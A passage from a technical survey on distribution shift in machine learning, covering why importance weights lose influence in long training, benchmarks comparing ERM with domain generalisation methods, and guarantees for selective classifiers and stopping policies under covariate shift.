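In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) reported the first systematic evidence on this question. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They weighted the loss by class, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the network assigned more test images to the class with the larger weight. This effect faded once the network fitted all its training labels. For most ratios, the share of test images labelled "dog" ended up about the same as with equal weights.

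Individual predictions were also similar. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is higher partly because it compares majority votes over nine runs. Still, the results do not suggest that the weights mattered more than the random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning, and again when they flipped 5% of the training labels in the image task. Such noise makes the true classes overlap, but the network could still memorise the finite training sample, including the wrong labels. In the running example, one label in ten in group A is negative. A network that takes individual scans as input could memorise those labels too, but a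 model with one parameter per group cannot.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, preserved part of the effect of reweighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also seemed to preserve part of it in a residual network, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help.

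When dog images were removed from the training set, networks labelled more images "cat", and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Byrd and Lipton therefore suggest subsampling when data are plentiful. Under covariate shift, however, subsampling can discard nearly all the data. If we had ten examples from C, then to match the test mix we could keep only ten of the 90 examples from B and two or three of the 900 from A.

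Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiment with ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the networks classified half of the cat and dog images as dogs, the correct share, regardless of the weights. Dropout again made no difference. An L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect when both classes were equally common in training, but not when one class was up to 16 times as common as the other. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear because Vo used only three runs per setting and the amount of training data varied with the imbalance.

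### Why the weights lose their influence

Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training data. Doubling all its parameters leaves the boundary in place but makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the log loss. No finite parameters minimise the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing them while the boundary converges. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary approaches the maximum-margin separator, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights do not change this limit. Giving a point a weight of 40 is the same as including it 40 times, and copies of a point do not move the maximum-margin separator.

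A positive training point with weight 40 at x = 1 and a negative one with weight 1 at x = −1 are enough to show the process. A logistic regression with score ax + b has its boundary at −b/a. Any boundary between −1 and 1 separates the points, and the maximum-margin separator is at 0.

Let m be the margin of a point, meaning its score if it is positive and minus its score if it is negative. The margins are a + b for the positive point and a − b for the negative one. If gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 and takes small steps, the margin of a point with weight w satisfies

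m + e^m = 1 + 2wt,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time t | Margin of the positive point | Margin of the negative point | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 5.3 | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 9.9 | −0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.2 | 14.5 | −0.11 |
| no limit | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The weight of 40 pushes the boundary away from the positive point at first. But the gap between the margins settles at ln 40, or about 3.7, while both margins keep growing, so the gap becomes small relative to them. This happens because the log loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so multiplying a small loss by 40 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 3.7.

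The table also shows how slowly the effect fades. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version of this result. For separable data and weights between 1/M and M, the distance between the direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction is at most of order

(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* · log t),

where n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest possible margin, and KL is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the normalised weights w with p*, the weights that the maximum-margin solution itself gives to the training points. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect the speed of convergence and not the limit. Because of the logarithm, halving the bound takes the square of the training time.

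For neural networks, Xu and colleagues show that the weights also don't change the limiting margin if the network separates the data and any L2 penalty is vanishingly small. When a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights affect its final boundary. Vo's experiments on two interlocking half-moons of points fit this account. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression still depended on the weights, but a small neural network, which could separate the half-moons, did not.

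### Penalties, early stopping and other losses

An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the importance weights keep some influence. If we add (μ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss in the two-point example, the final boundary is at −0.88 for μ = 10, −0.41 for μ = 0.1 and −0.22 for μ = 0.001. Without importance weights, it is at 0 for every μ. The correction therefore depends on the penalty as well as the density ratio, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the right amount. Importance-weighted cross-validation could be used to choose it, although its scores may be too noisy to help.

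Early stopping also keeps the parameters small, and many practitioners stop well before the effect of weighting disappears. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton's most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. When they corrected for a change in class frequencies across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting helped early in training, but the benefit faded. The best time to stop is as hard to choose as the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose it by weighted accuracy on a validation set, which improved test accuracy for every weighted loss they tried.

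Their main proposal is to change the loss. Instead of falling exponentially, it falls like 1/m^α for large margins, where α is a positive number. For a linear model on separable data, the direction of the parameters then approaches the one that minimises

Σ w_i / m_i^α,

where the m_i are the margins for parameters of length 1. This limit depends on the weights. In the two-point example with α = 1, the margins approach a fixed ratio of 40^(1/3), or about 3.4, and the boundary stays at −0.55 however long training lasts.

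Their theory considers two classes, one of which is τ times as common as the other in training, while both are equally common at test time. The usual importance weight for the rare class is τ, but their guarantee requires a weight close to τ³. With that weight, the test error tends to zero under their assumptions, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. With a weight of τ³, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of test risk, so the original justification for importance weighting does not apply.

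Wang and colleagues then trained networks until they fitted all the training labels. One task used ten times as many images of cats as of dogs. The other was to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with training groups of 33 to 1,446 images. The new loss with weights was up to 9% more accurate than weighted log loss. Its advantage over other corrections for imbalance was less clear. On the cats and dogs, one rival loss was 58.6% accurate when tuned over its published range of settings, but a wider search raised its accuracy by ten percentage points, two points above that of the new loss.

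### Weights that change during training

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to methods that update the weights during training. The extended result applies to importance weighting and most forms of DRO, including Group DRO, which repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high loss.

A small example illustrates the result for squared loss. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. The parameters (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can move the parameters only along the direction of the input, so it ends at (1, 2), and weighting the example changes only how fast it gets there. Zhai and colleagues prove that reweighting also leaves the final parameters unchanged with n examples if the inputs are linearly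 independent, the weights converge to positive values and the steps are small enough. For wide neural networks, the gap between the predictions of the reweighted and ERM models approaches zero as the width grows.

They also prove that a weak L2 penalty does not change this. If the penalised model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most order √ε. For log loss, the guarantee covers only test inputs far enough from the boundary, and the required distance shrinks very slowly as ε falls, which is why a penalty of 0.001 could still move the boundary noticeably in the two-point example.

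Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not infinitely wide and that people often stop training early, but reply that benchmark studies found little improvement over ERM even with early stopping. This empirical argument depends on how well those benchmarks represent the shifts reweighting was designed for. They cite losses with polynomial tails as a promising way to restore the influence of weights, so their theorems do not conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. The theorems also do not cover the RBA classifier, which uses the density ratio in the predictor and not just as a training weight.

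### Changes in classes, groups and inputs

The results on training dynamics hold for any positive, finite weights, so they apply to density ratios w(x) as well as class weights. If Q(x) is zero at a training input, however, that example has zero weight and drops out of the loss, which can move the boundary. Whether the weights' loss of influence matters depends on the kind of shift.

When class frequencies change and the classes overlap, the probability of a label given the input changes too, so even a perfect model of the training distribution needs correction. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a network that had learnt the true relation between inputs and labels would not need reweighting. Byrd and Lipton make a similar point about their image task, where a flexible enough model can represent the true labels.

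However, a network can fit the training labels without learning the true relation. In the two-point example, the true boundary could be anywhere between −1 and 1. If many test inputs lie in that gap, the true boundary's position matters a great deal, but the weights carry no information about it. They can only push the network's boundary away from heavily weighted training points.

Xu and colleagues give a reason why that might still help under covariate shift. For a network with H layers and any margin γ > 0, they prove that the test error is, with high probability, at most

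(weighted share of training examples with margin below γ) + C · √d₂ / (γ · H^((H−1)/2) · √n),

plus smaller terms. The weights in the first term are the exact density ratios, C is the largest length of an input, and d₂ is the second moment of w(x). For groups A to C, √d₂ is about 4.7. Training with weights w(x) for a limited time can increase the margins at inputs that are common under Q, which reduces the first term. This is an argument about an upper bound, so it does not prove that weighting reduces the error itself. The bound also assumes that P and Q have the same support, which rules out group D.

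Vo tried to test covariate shift directly by merging cats and dogs into "animal", and cars and trucks into "vehicle". The mix within each new class differed between training and test, so the correct weights were known. But all three models, including one trained without any shift, were about 50.3% accurate, no better than guessing. Vo attributes this to the variety within each class and concedes that the dataset may have been unsuitable. Since the model without a shift also failed, the experiment does not show whether weighting helps.

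| Work | What differs between training and test | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd and Lipton | class frequencies | experiments |
| Vo | class frequencies, and inputs in one inconclusive test | experiments |
| Xu and colleagues | any positive weights for the training dynamics, inputs for the error bound | theory and small simulations |
| Wang and colleagues | class frequencies, and group frequencies in CelebA | theory and experiments |
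| Zhai and colleagues | mainly group frequencies, but the theorems allow other weights | theory and a test on six images |

The CelebA groups combine hair colour with gender, so changing their frequencies can also change the probability of a hair colour given the rest of the image. So there is strong evidence that weights lose their influence in long training on separable data, but little direct evidence on how density-ratio weights affect the test error of deep networks under pure covariate shift.

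Such weights are also hard to obtain for images. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* describes a circular problem in which training the classifier requires the density ratio, but estimating that ratio on complex data requires features from a trained classifier. The paper discusses a natural first step, which is to learn those features from unweighted data.

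### ERM and its rivals on natural shifts

Most benchmarks of natural shift mix covariate shift with other changes, so they do not test importance weighting alone. In domain generalisation, a learner might train on labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to classify sketches. It receives no sketches in advance, so it cannot estimate w(x). Photographs and sketches also hardly overlap, and the relation between image and label may change along with the images. These benchmarks do still show whether ERM is a weak baseline.

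In DomainBed (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM could match or beat many specialised methods. WILDS (2021), a collection of shifts from real applications, gave similar results. According to Zhai and colleagues, no alternative improved on ERM in most of the cases the two studies covered.

Later gains on the same datasets are mostly small. For PACS, a common test made up of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 85.5% for ERM, 84.4% for Group DRO and 86.5% for Arith, a method from 2025. On VLCS, another image benchmark, Arith leads ERM by 1.9 percentage points. The figures come from several papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of these gaps. However, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports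 that its method improved most of the existing methods to which it was added, and that it improved the best known results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using inputs that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and gave ERM and eight specialised methods the same data splits and tuning procedure. They chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, because the test domain was meant to be unknown. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training on several domains. The action-recognition results are for video with sound, and the last column is for a model trained on the test domain.

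| Task | ERM | Average of the eight methods | Best of the eight | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits the sentiment task, but the best method for motor faults gained more than eight points. It is hard to know which method to use, since the one that did best on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM. Picking the best of eight after seeing the test results also overstates the benefit to someone who must choose beforehand. In most tasks, even the best methods remained far below the model trained on the test domain, so ERM's strength relative to its rivals does not mean it handles these shifts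 well.

### Model size and pretraining

If the training method makes little difference, a larger model or a better starting point may matter more. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies how model size affects test error under pure covariate shift. The model passes each input through a layer of random, fixed features and fits only the final layer, by ridge regression. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculated its test error exactly in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features all grow together. Once the model had more features than training examples, adding more features never increased the test error under the shift.

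They also found that errors with and without a shift rise and fall together. For models with more features than examples and no penalty, the two errors lie exactly on a straight line. Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image classifiers. A gain of one percentage point on CIFAR-10 tended to go with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a version with a natural shift. If this pattern holds, improving ordinary accuracy is a reasonable way to improve accuracy under the shift.

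The theory covers only normally distributed inputs with a linear relation between input and label. Its results also depend on how the penalty is tuned. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned it on the shifted test distribution, error never rose as the model grew. When they tuned it on the training distribution, as users without test labels normally would, error peaked at intermediate model sizes and then fell.

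Zhai and colleagues recommend pretraining because it changes the model's starting point and the data that shape it. Under their theorems, the final model depends on both of these but not on the importance weights. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) measured how far apart images of the same class from different domains lie in a network's internal features. On PACS, the average score was 0.54 for a pretrained model and 1.37 for one trained by ERM, where lower means closer. On TerraIncognita, the scores were 0.63 and 3.31. The measure is the paper's own, and closer features do not guarantee correct labels, but the differences are large.

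Special training methods also help less with large pretrained models. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes vision transformers from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, as among the most widely used starting points for image tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compared ordinary ERM on pooled data with a version that also receives information about the domain, using features from three model families, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The extra information helped in most configurations, particularly with medium-sized models, but the gain was marginal or absent with the largest CLIP and DINOv2 models. On PACS, the domain-informed version with a linear classifier reached averages of up to 98.6%, far above the 85.5% for ERM in the older comparison, although the two set-ups differ.

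Some of that improvement may come from a smaller shift. A very large pretraining collection probably includes many sketches, so the network that supplies the features has probably been trained on sketches even if the final classifier has not. Pretraining could help in the same way with scans from group D, by giving them features close to those of labelled scans that show similar signs of disease. The prediction for D would still depend on whether scans with similar features share a label.

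## How much abstention costs in rejected inputs and computation

If it is unclear whether pretrained features work for group D, abstaining on that group is still the safe choice. But PQ learning limits rejections only on P, and the rejections someone has to handle are on Q.

### From rejections on P to rejections on Q

Let rej_Q be the share of inputs from Q that a selective classifier rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two inequalities that link it to rej_P, the corresponding share for P. One uses the total variation distance,

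TV(P, Q) = Σ max(Q(x) − P(x), 0),

which is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no inputs in common. The *distance bound* is

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we sum Q(x) − P(x) over the rejected inputs, which gives rej_Q − rej_P. The sum is largest when the classifier rejects exactly the inputs with Q(x) > P(x), and it then equals the distance.

The *ratio bound* applies only to inputs with Q(x) ≤ Λ · P(x). The rejected inputs among these make up at most Λ · rej_P of the test distribution, because each one adds Q(x) to rej_Q and at least Q(x)/Λ to rej_P.

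In the running example, the distance is 0.80, the sum of 0.31 from group B, 0.39 from C and 0.10 from D. With Λ = 40, the ratio bound covers A, B and C, so we have to add at most 0.10 for D.

| Rejected groups | rej_P | rej_Q | Distance bound | Ratio bound plus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C and D | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| B, C and D | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | above 1 |

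The distance bound is exact in the last row, where the classifier rejects every group that is more common at test time. It is very loose in the first row, because it allows for rejections in B and C that never happen. The ratio bound is exact when the rejected overlapping inputs all have a ratio of Λ, as C does. It becomes useless once the classifier also rejects B, because it then applies C's ratio of 40 to B as well.

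We can get a sharper result by repeating the proof of the distance bound with Λ · P(x) in place of P(x):

rej_Q ≤ D_Λ + Λ · rej_P, where D_Λ = Σ max(Q(x) − Λ · P(x), 0).

Setting Λ = 1 gives the distance bound. With Λ = 40 the right-hand side is 0.10 + 40 · rej_P, and with Λ = 4.4 it is about 0.46 + 4.4 · rej_P. The smaller of these two values is exact in all three rows.

A low rejection rate on P can therefore accompany a high one on Q. For intervals and 100,000 examples of each kind, the PQ guarantee limited the rejection rate on P to about 4.5%. With density ratios like those in the table, the rejection rate on Q could then be as high as 66%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the worst case for a given rej_P is a classifier that rejects the inputs with the highest density ratios, which sensible classifiers tend to do.

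In their own, more encouraging example, a classifier learns to recognise edible mushrooms from 100 equally common species and is then tested on ten equally common species, nine of which were in the training data. The distance between the distributions is 0.91, but a classifier that rejects nothing from P rejects at most the one new species, which makes up 10% of test inputs.

A user with unlabelled test inputs can measure rej_Q by running the classifier, so the bounds matter most before that. Afterwards, the difference rej_Q − rej_P is a lower bound on the distance between P and Q. Rejections can still fall mostly on one group of people, which cannot be seen from the average rate.

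The guarantee can also cover several test populations at once, but this requires more data. Goldwasser and colleagues mix unlabelled inputs from P and from k test distributions into one batch and divide the permitted error by k + 1. This keeps the classifier's combined error over P and all k test distributions within the original limit. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so a classifier for three test hospitals needs about 16 times as much.

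### A fixed price for abstaining

PQ learning does not directly penalise rejecting a test input. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) instead assign a fixed penalty of c to each abstention and 1 to each mistake, as in Chow's rule, and average the penalties over the test inputs.

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm first fits a classifier h by ERM. It then considers every classifier in the class that agrees with all the training labels, since any of them could be the true rule. It chooses the probability of abstaining on each test input to minimise the loss under whichever of these classifiers makes it largest. Abstaining wherever the consistent classifiers disagree would be too cautious because, as they point out, it can mean rejecting every test input even when P and Q are equal.

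If the class has VC dimension d and contains the true rule, the expected loss with n inputs of each kind is at most

c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

The second term is the usual bound for learning without a shift, so the extra loss is c, the loss per abstention, times the distance TV(P, Q). The proof uses a hypothetical helper who knows P and Q and can turn the test sample into a sample from P by replacing, on average, a fraction TV(P, Q) of its inputs. Abstaining on those inputs adds c · TV(P, Q) to the loss, and the usual bound applies to the rest. The algorithm has no information about which inputs the helper would replace, but it minimises a worst-case loss that can be calculated in full, so its result is at least as good as the helper's.

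Kalai and Kanade also prove a sharper version, in which the bound is the smallest value over Λ ≥ 1 of

c · D_Λ + Λ · 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

A larger Λ reduces abstentions but allows more errors where training data are sparse. The next table shows this trade-off in the running example with c = 0.25 and d = 2, assuming for now that every input has one correct label.

| n | Λ = 1 | Λ = 4.4 | Λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
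| 1,000 | 0.246 | 0.319 | 1.873 |
| 10,000 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.263 |
| 100,000 | 0.201 | 0.117 | 0.054 |

With 1,000 examples, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss is little or no better than the 0.25 loss from abstaining on everything. With 100,000 examples, the bound is about a fifth of that. It can never fall below 0.025, the loss from abstaining on group D.

#### Two objectives compared

The two objectives can lead to different decisions about the same input. Suppose h has probability e of being wrong at x. To minimise rej_P + err_Q, a learner should reject x if e · Q(x) > P(x), that is, if e > P(x)/Q(x). With a fixed penalty c for abstaining, it should reject x if e > c. PQ learning is therefore equivalent to setting the penalty at P(x)/Q(x), which is 0.225 in B, 0.025 in C and zero in D. If h is wrong on 10% of inputs in C, rejecting every input in C minimises the PQ objective, which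 sends 40% of test inputs to a person. With a fixed penalty of 0.25, answering them is better.

A fixed penalty per abstention suits users who can quantify how bad an abstention is, while PQ learning suits those who mainly want the classifier to keep working on familiar inputs, whatever else arrives.

The bound for a fixed loss c per abstention avoids the √(d/n) term that is unavoidable in PQ learning, but the total loss it allows is not necessarily smaller. In the example behind the PQ lower bound, P is spread over 80,000 numbers and Q over 400 of them, so the total variation distance between them is 0.995. The term c · TV(P, Q) is then large enough to cover abstaining on nearly every test input. Using a fixed loss per abstention does remove the separate limit on rejecting inputs from P.

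Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantee is formally stronger than the PQ guarantee. Running their algorithm on a test set mostly of inputs from P, with a suitably small abstention loss c, gives a PQ bound of order √(d/n) in expectation. Converting a PQ learner to their setting gives a loss of c · TV(P, Q) plus a term of order √(d/n), which is worse than their d/n.

Their covariate shift bound holds only on average over samples because the number of test inputs from regions where P has no probability mass varies by chance, and no algorithm can prevent this. If half of Q's probability mass lies in such a region, a batch of 100 test inputs contains about 50 from it, give or take five, and the learner's loss increases with that number.

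### Noisy labels

The guarantees so far assume that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where the best classifier has an error of up to η on both distributions. They construct problems in which the expected value of err_Q + rej_P is at least √(η/8) for every learner, however much data it has.

With η = 0.02, the construction has ten special inputs. Each has a probability of 0.01 in training, one other input makes up the remaining 0.90, and all training labels are negative. Test inputs are spread evenly over the ten, and one of them, chosen at random, is now positive. The classifier that labels only this input positive has an error of 0.01 in training and zero at test time, but nothing in the data reveals which input it is. The learner's options are:

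- Rejecting all ten inputs rejects 10% of P.
- Labelling them all negative gives an error of 10% on Q.
- Labelling them all positive gives an error of 90% on Q.

Rejecting some and labelling the others negative also gives a total of 10%. The total is therefore at least five times η for every option, and the general formula gives a lower bound of 0.05.

The construction is not strict covariate shift, because one input has a negative label in training and a positive one at test time. The setting requires only that a single classifier does well on both distributions. The result is a warning about approximately correct models but does not show that random label noise alone has the same effect.

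Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit, but the constants are large. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, its error on Q is at most 2√(2η) + 2η and its rejection rate on P is at most 4√(2η). These bounds are 44% and 80% for η = 0.02, and they fall to about 3% and 6% only for much smaller values, such as η = 0.0001. The user must also know η in advance, because it determines how much another classifier may disagree with h on the training data. If the algorithm required complete agreement, as it does without noise, it might exclude the best classifier in the class.

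In the running example, the best classifier labels A and B positive and C negative. It misclassifies 12.8% of training inputs and at least 25% of test inputs, so both bounds exceed 1.

The situation is better if the noise is random and the class contains the rule that gives the more probable label at each input. This is called Massart noise, and it fits groups A to C, where the less probable label has a probability of at most 0.4. Goldwasser and colleagues use a separate, larger sample to learn cleaned-up training labels, then run Rejectron on those. The original guarantee then holds again, with errors counted against the more probable label.

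The extra sample needs on the order of d · n² / (δ² · (1 − 2η)²) examples, where η is now the highest noise rate at any input. With n = 1,000, d = 2, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.4, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ examples, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case figure for a general class. For four known groups, a majority vote within each group would usually find the more probable label from the original 1,000 examples.

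### What the learner has to compute

Rejectron finds each rival classifier with an ERM oracle, a subroutine that takes any labelled dataset and returns a classifier with the fewest errors on it. For n = 1,000, the dataset in each call has about a million rows, most of them copies, but software that accepts weighted examples needs only 2,000 rows.

Rejectron makes few calls to its oracle, but each may be very hard to compute, because usually no classifier in the class fits the artificial dataset perfectly. Minimising errors on such data can be far harder than fitting clean labels. Kalai and Kanade, whose classification algorithm uses the same kind of oracle and counts each abstention as a fixed loss, note that the task is NP-hard even for simple classes such as disjunctions. They add that ordinary software, such as neural networks, has often worked well in place of an oracle, but without guarantees.

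The algorithm for linear regression does not need the oracle. It must find the linear function that differs most from h on the test inputs while fitting the training data nearly as well as h does. Maximising a squared difference is hard in general, but here it reduces to optimising a quadratic function subject to two quadratic constraints, which known algorithms can do in polynomial time.

#### Reliable learning

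In the paper that introduced Slice-and-Dice, Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is equivalent in difficulty to *reliable learning*. A positive reliable learner receives examples with arbitrary labels, which any classifier in the class might not fit perfectly. It must return a classifier whose false positive rate is at most ε and whose false negative rate is at most ε above the lowest rate among classifiers in the class that have no false positives. A negative reliable learner has the same task with false positives and false negatives swapped. A class is reliably learnable if both tasks can be done in polynomial time.

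The one-sided requirement suits the way PQ learning separates test inputs from training inputs. A false positive means rejecting an input typical of P, which the definition of PQ learning strictly limits, while a false negative means keeping a test input, which does no harm if h labels it correctly.

Reliable learning appears to be harder than learning from clean labels without a shift, but easier than *agnostic* learning (learning with arbitrary noise), which is what an ERM oracle does. The evidence comes from two classes of rules for strings of bits.

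A parity rule labels a string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parities from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of this problem. Kalai and Kanade observe that parities are nevertheless PQ-learnable. One such learner uses the fact that the labels of two strings determine the label of their bitwise sum. It answers when a new string is a sum of training strings and rejects the string otherwise, so it makes no errors on any Q. With strings of b bits and n training examples, it rejects on average at most b/(n + 1) of P, because at most b of any n + 1 strings can fail to be a sum of the others. For 100 bits and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 1%.

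A conjunction labels a string positive if it meets every condition on a list. Conjunctions are easy to learn from clean labels without a shift. But an efficient PQ learner for them would yield an efficient learner for formulas that join several conjunctions with "or", and finding one has been an open problem for decades. Efficient PQ learning of conjunctions for every P is therefore probably infeasible. Efficient learning for every P is probably also infeasible when the learner may reject the whole test set, since Klivans and colleagues showed that such a learner can be converted into a PQ learner.

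### Rejecting the whole test set

Learners for testable distribution shift (TDS) have an advantage when the training distribution has a known form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* reports that the first TDS algorithms were efficient for linear classifiers (halfspaces), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and Boolean formulas. All of them assumed that inputs came from a standard distribution, such as a normal one.

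In the running example, rejecting everything would mean rejecting inputs from group A too, even though that group has 900 training examples.

The early TDS algorithms could also reject a batch because of a very small shift. They compare averages of low-degree polynomials, such as x² or x⁴, between the test inputs and the training distribution. Suppose the training distribution P is standard normal and 0.1% of test inputs have been replaced by the value 10. The distance from P is only 0.001, but the average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 13. A test that requires the averages to match will reject the batch.

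The 2024 paper instead removes outliers region by region, much as Chandrasekaran and colleagues' later method does. In the example, it could discard the inputs at 10 and remove almost nothing from P. For a user-chosen parameter a between 0 and 1, the procedure removes at most a · TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of P. The averages of squared polynomials over the remaining test inputs may still be up to 200/a times those under P. A smaller a therefore lowers the limit on how much of P is removed, but allows more distortion in the inputs to the later learning step.

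This procedure gives PQ learners for several classes, and TDS learners that accept a test set when the distance is at most of order ε. The running time for inputs with b dimensions is b^k, where the exponent k is given below up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Training inputs | k for PQ learning | k for tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, no label noise | normal | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
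| Halfspaces, noisy labels | normal or uniform bits | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | normal or uniform bits | m⁶/ε⁴ | m⁶/ε² |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | log(s/ε) | log(s/ε) |
| Formulas of size s and depth m | uniform bits | √s · (log(s/ε))^(5m/2) | √s · (log(s/ε))^(5m/2) |

For a fixed ε, these times are polynomial in the number of dimensions. The times of earlier PQ algorithms were not, even for halfspaces with normally distributed inputs. But "efficient" here means only that the time is polynomial, and the exponent can be very large. With ε = 0.1, it is of order 10,000 for noisy halfspaces, though only a small multiple of log(1/ε) for halfspaces without noise. The results also require P to have the assumed form, which the distribution of lung scans does not.

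### Policies that stop

In imitation learning, a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) learns by copying an expert. One wrong action can lead to situations the expert never faced, so stopping in time may matter more than acting well afterwards. Goel and colleagues extended PQ learning to this setting in 2026.

The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment. For a self-driving car, these could be full driving records from one fleet and dashcam footage, without steering commands, from other cities. The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop and hand over control. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must perform at most ε worse than the expert until it stops.

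Running Rejectron separately at every step means the errors from all H steps must together stay within a single limit, so the number of demonstrations needed grows with H². For 100 steps, that is a factor of 10,000.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, works with whole runs instead. It picks a base policy that matches all the demonstrations, along with a small set of other matching policies called validators. It follows the base policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. The base policy could still depart from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. If the expert and nine validators were independent draws from the same pool, then by symmetry the expert would be the first to disagree at most one time in ten. A minimax argument shows that some way of choosing validators does equally well against every possible expert, even though the real expert is not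 a random draw.

The number of validators therefore depends on the permitted error and not on the length of the run. For a finite class of N deterministic policies whose total cost per run is bounded, the number of demonstrations is of order log N/ε², up to logarithmic factors, whatever the run length H. Goel and colleagues prove that if the expert acts partly at random, even a single step can require on the order of 1/ε³ labelled demonstrations, so halving ε can take eight times as many instead of four.

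As in PQ learning, nothing limits how often the policy stops in the test environment, which is a serious problem in long runs. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of being unfamiliar, and the policy stopped at the first unfamiliar step, only 0.6% of runs would finish. The definition also doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops. This is reasonable if a person can take over at once, but less reasonable if the policy is driving a car and stops halfway through a turn.

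## Whether unsupported inputs can be recognised in practice

A policy needs some signal that a situation is unfamiliar in order to stop in time. Minimax prediction and abstention need a similar signal for each input, before anyone knows its label. In the running example, we know P and Q for every group, so we can see that D has no support. With scans or text, a user has to compute the signal from data.

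### Four signals and how they fail

The table gives the main candidates for the four groups. The last two rows measure disagreement as the range of probabilities for a positive label among models that fit 1,000 training examples almost as well as the best model in their class (with a likelihood at least one seventh as high).

| Signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the two-parameter logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
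| Training density P(x) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Density ratio Q(x)/P(x) | 0.11 | 4.4 | 40 | no finite value |
| Train-versus-test classifier, probability of "training" | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Range of fits, one parameter per group | 0.88–0.92 | 0.50–0.70 | 0.04–0.50 | 0–1 |
| Range of fits, two-parameter logistic regression | 0.88–0.92 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.10–0.35 | 0.01–0.12 |

A model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any label. Computing it needs no extra data or training, but it is only as reliable as the model's extrapolation. The logistic regression is most confident in D, where it has no data, because it extends the trend it learned across A to C.

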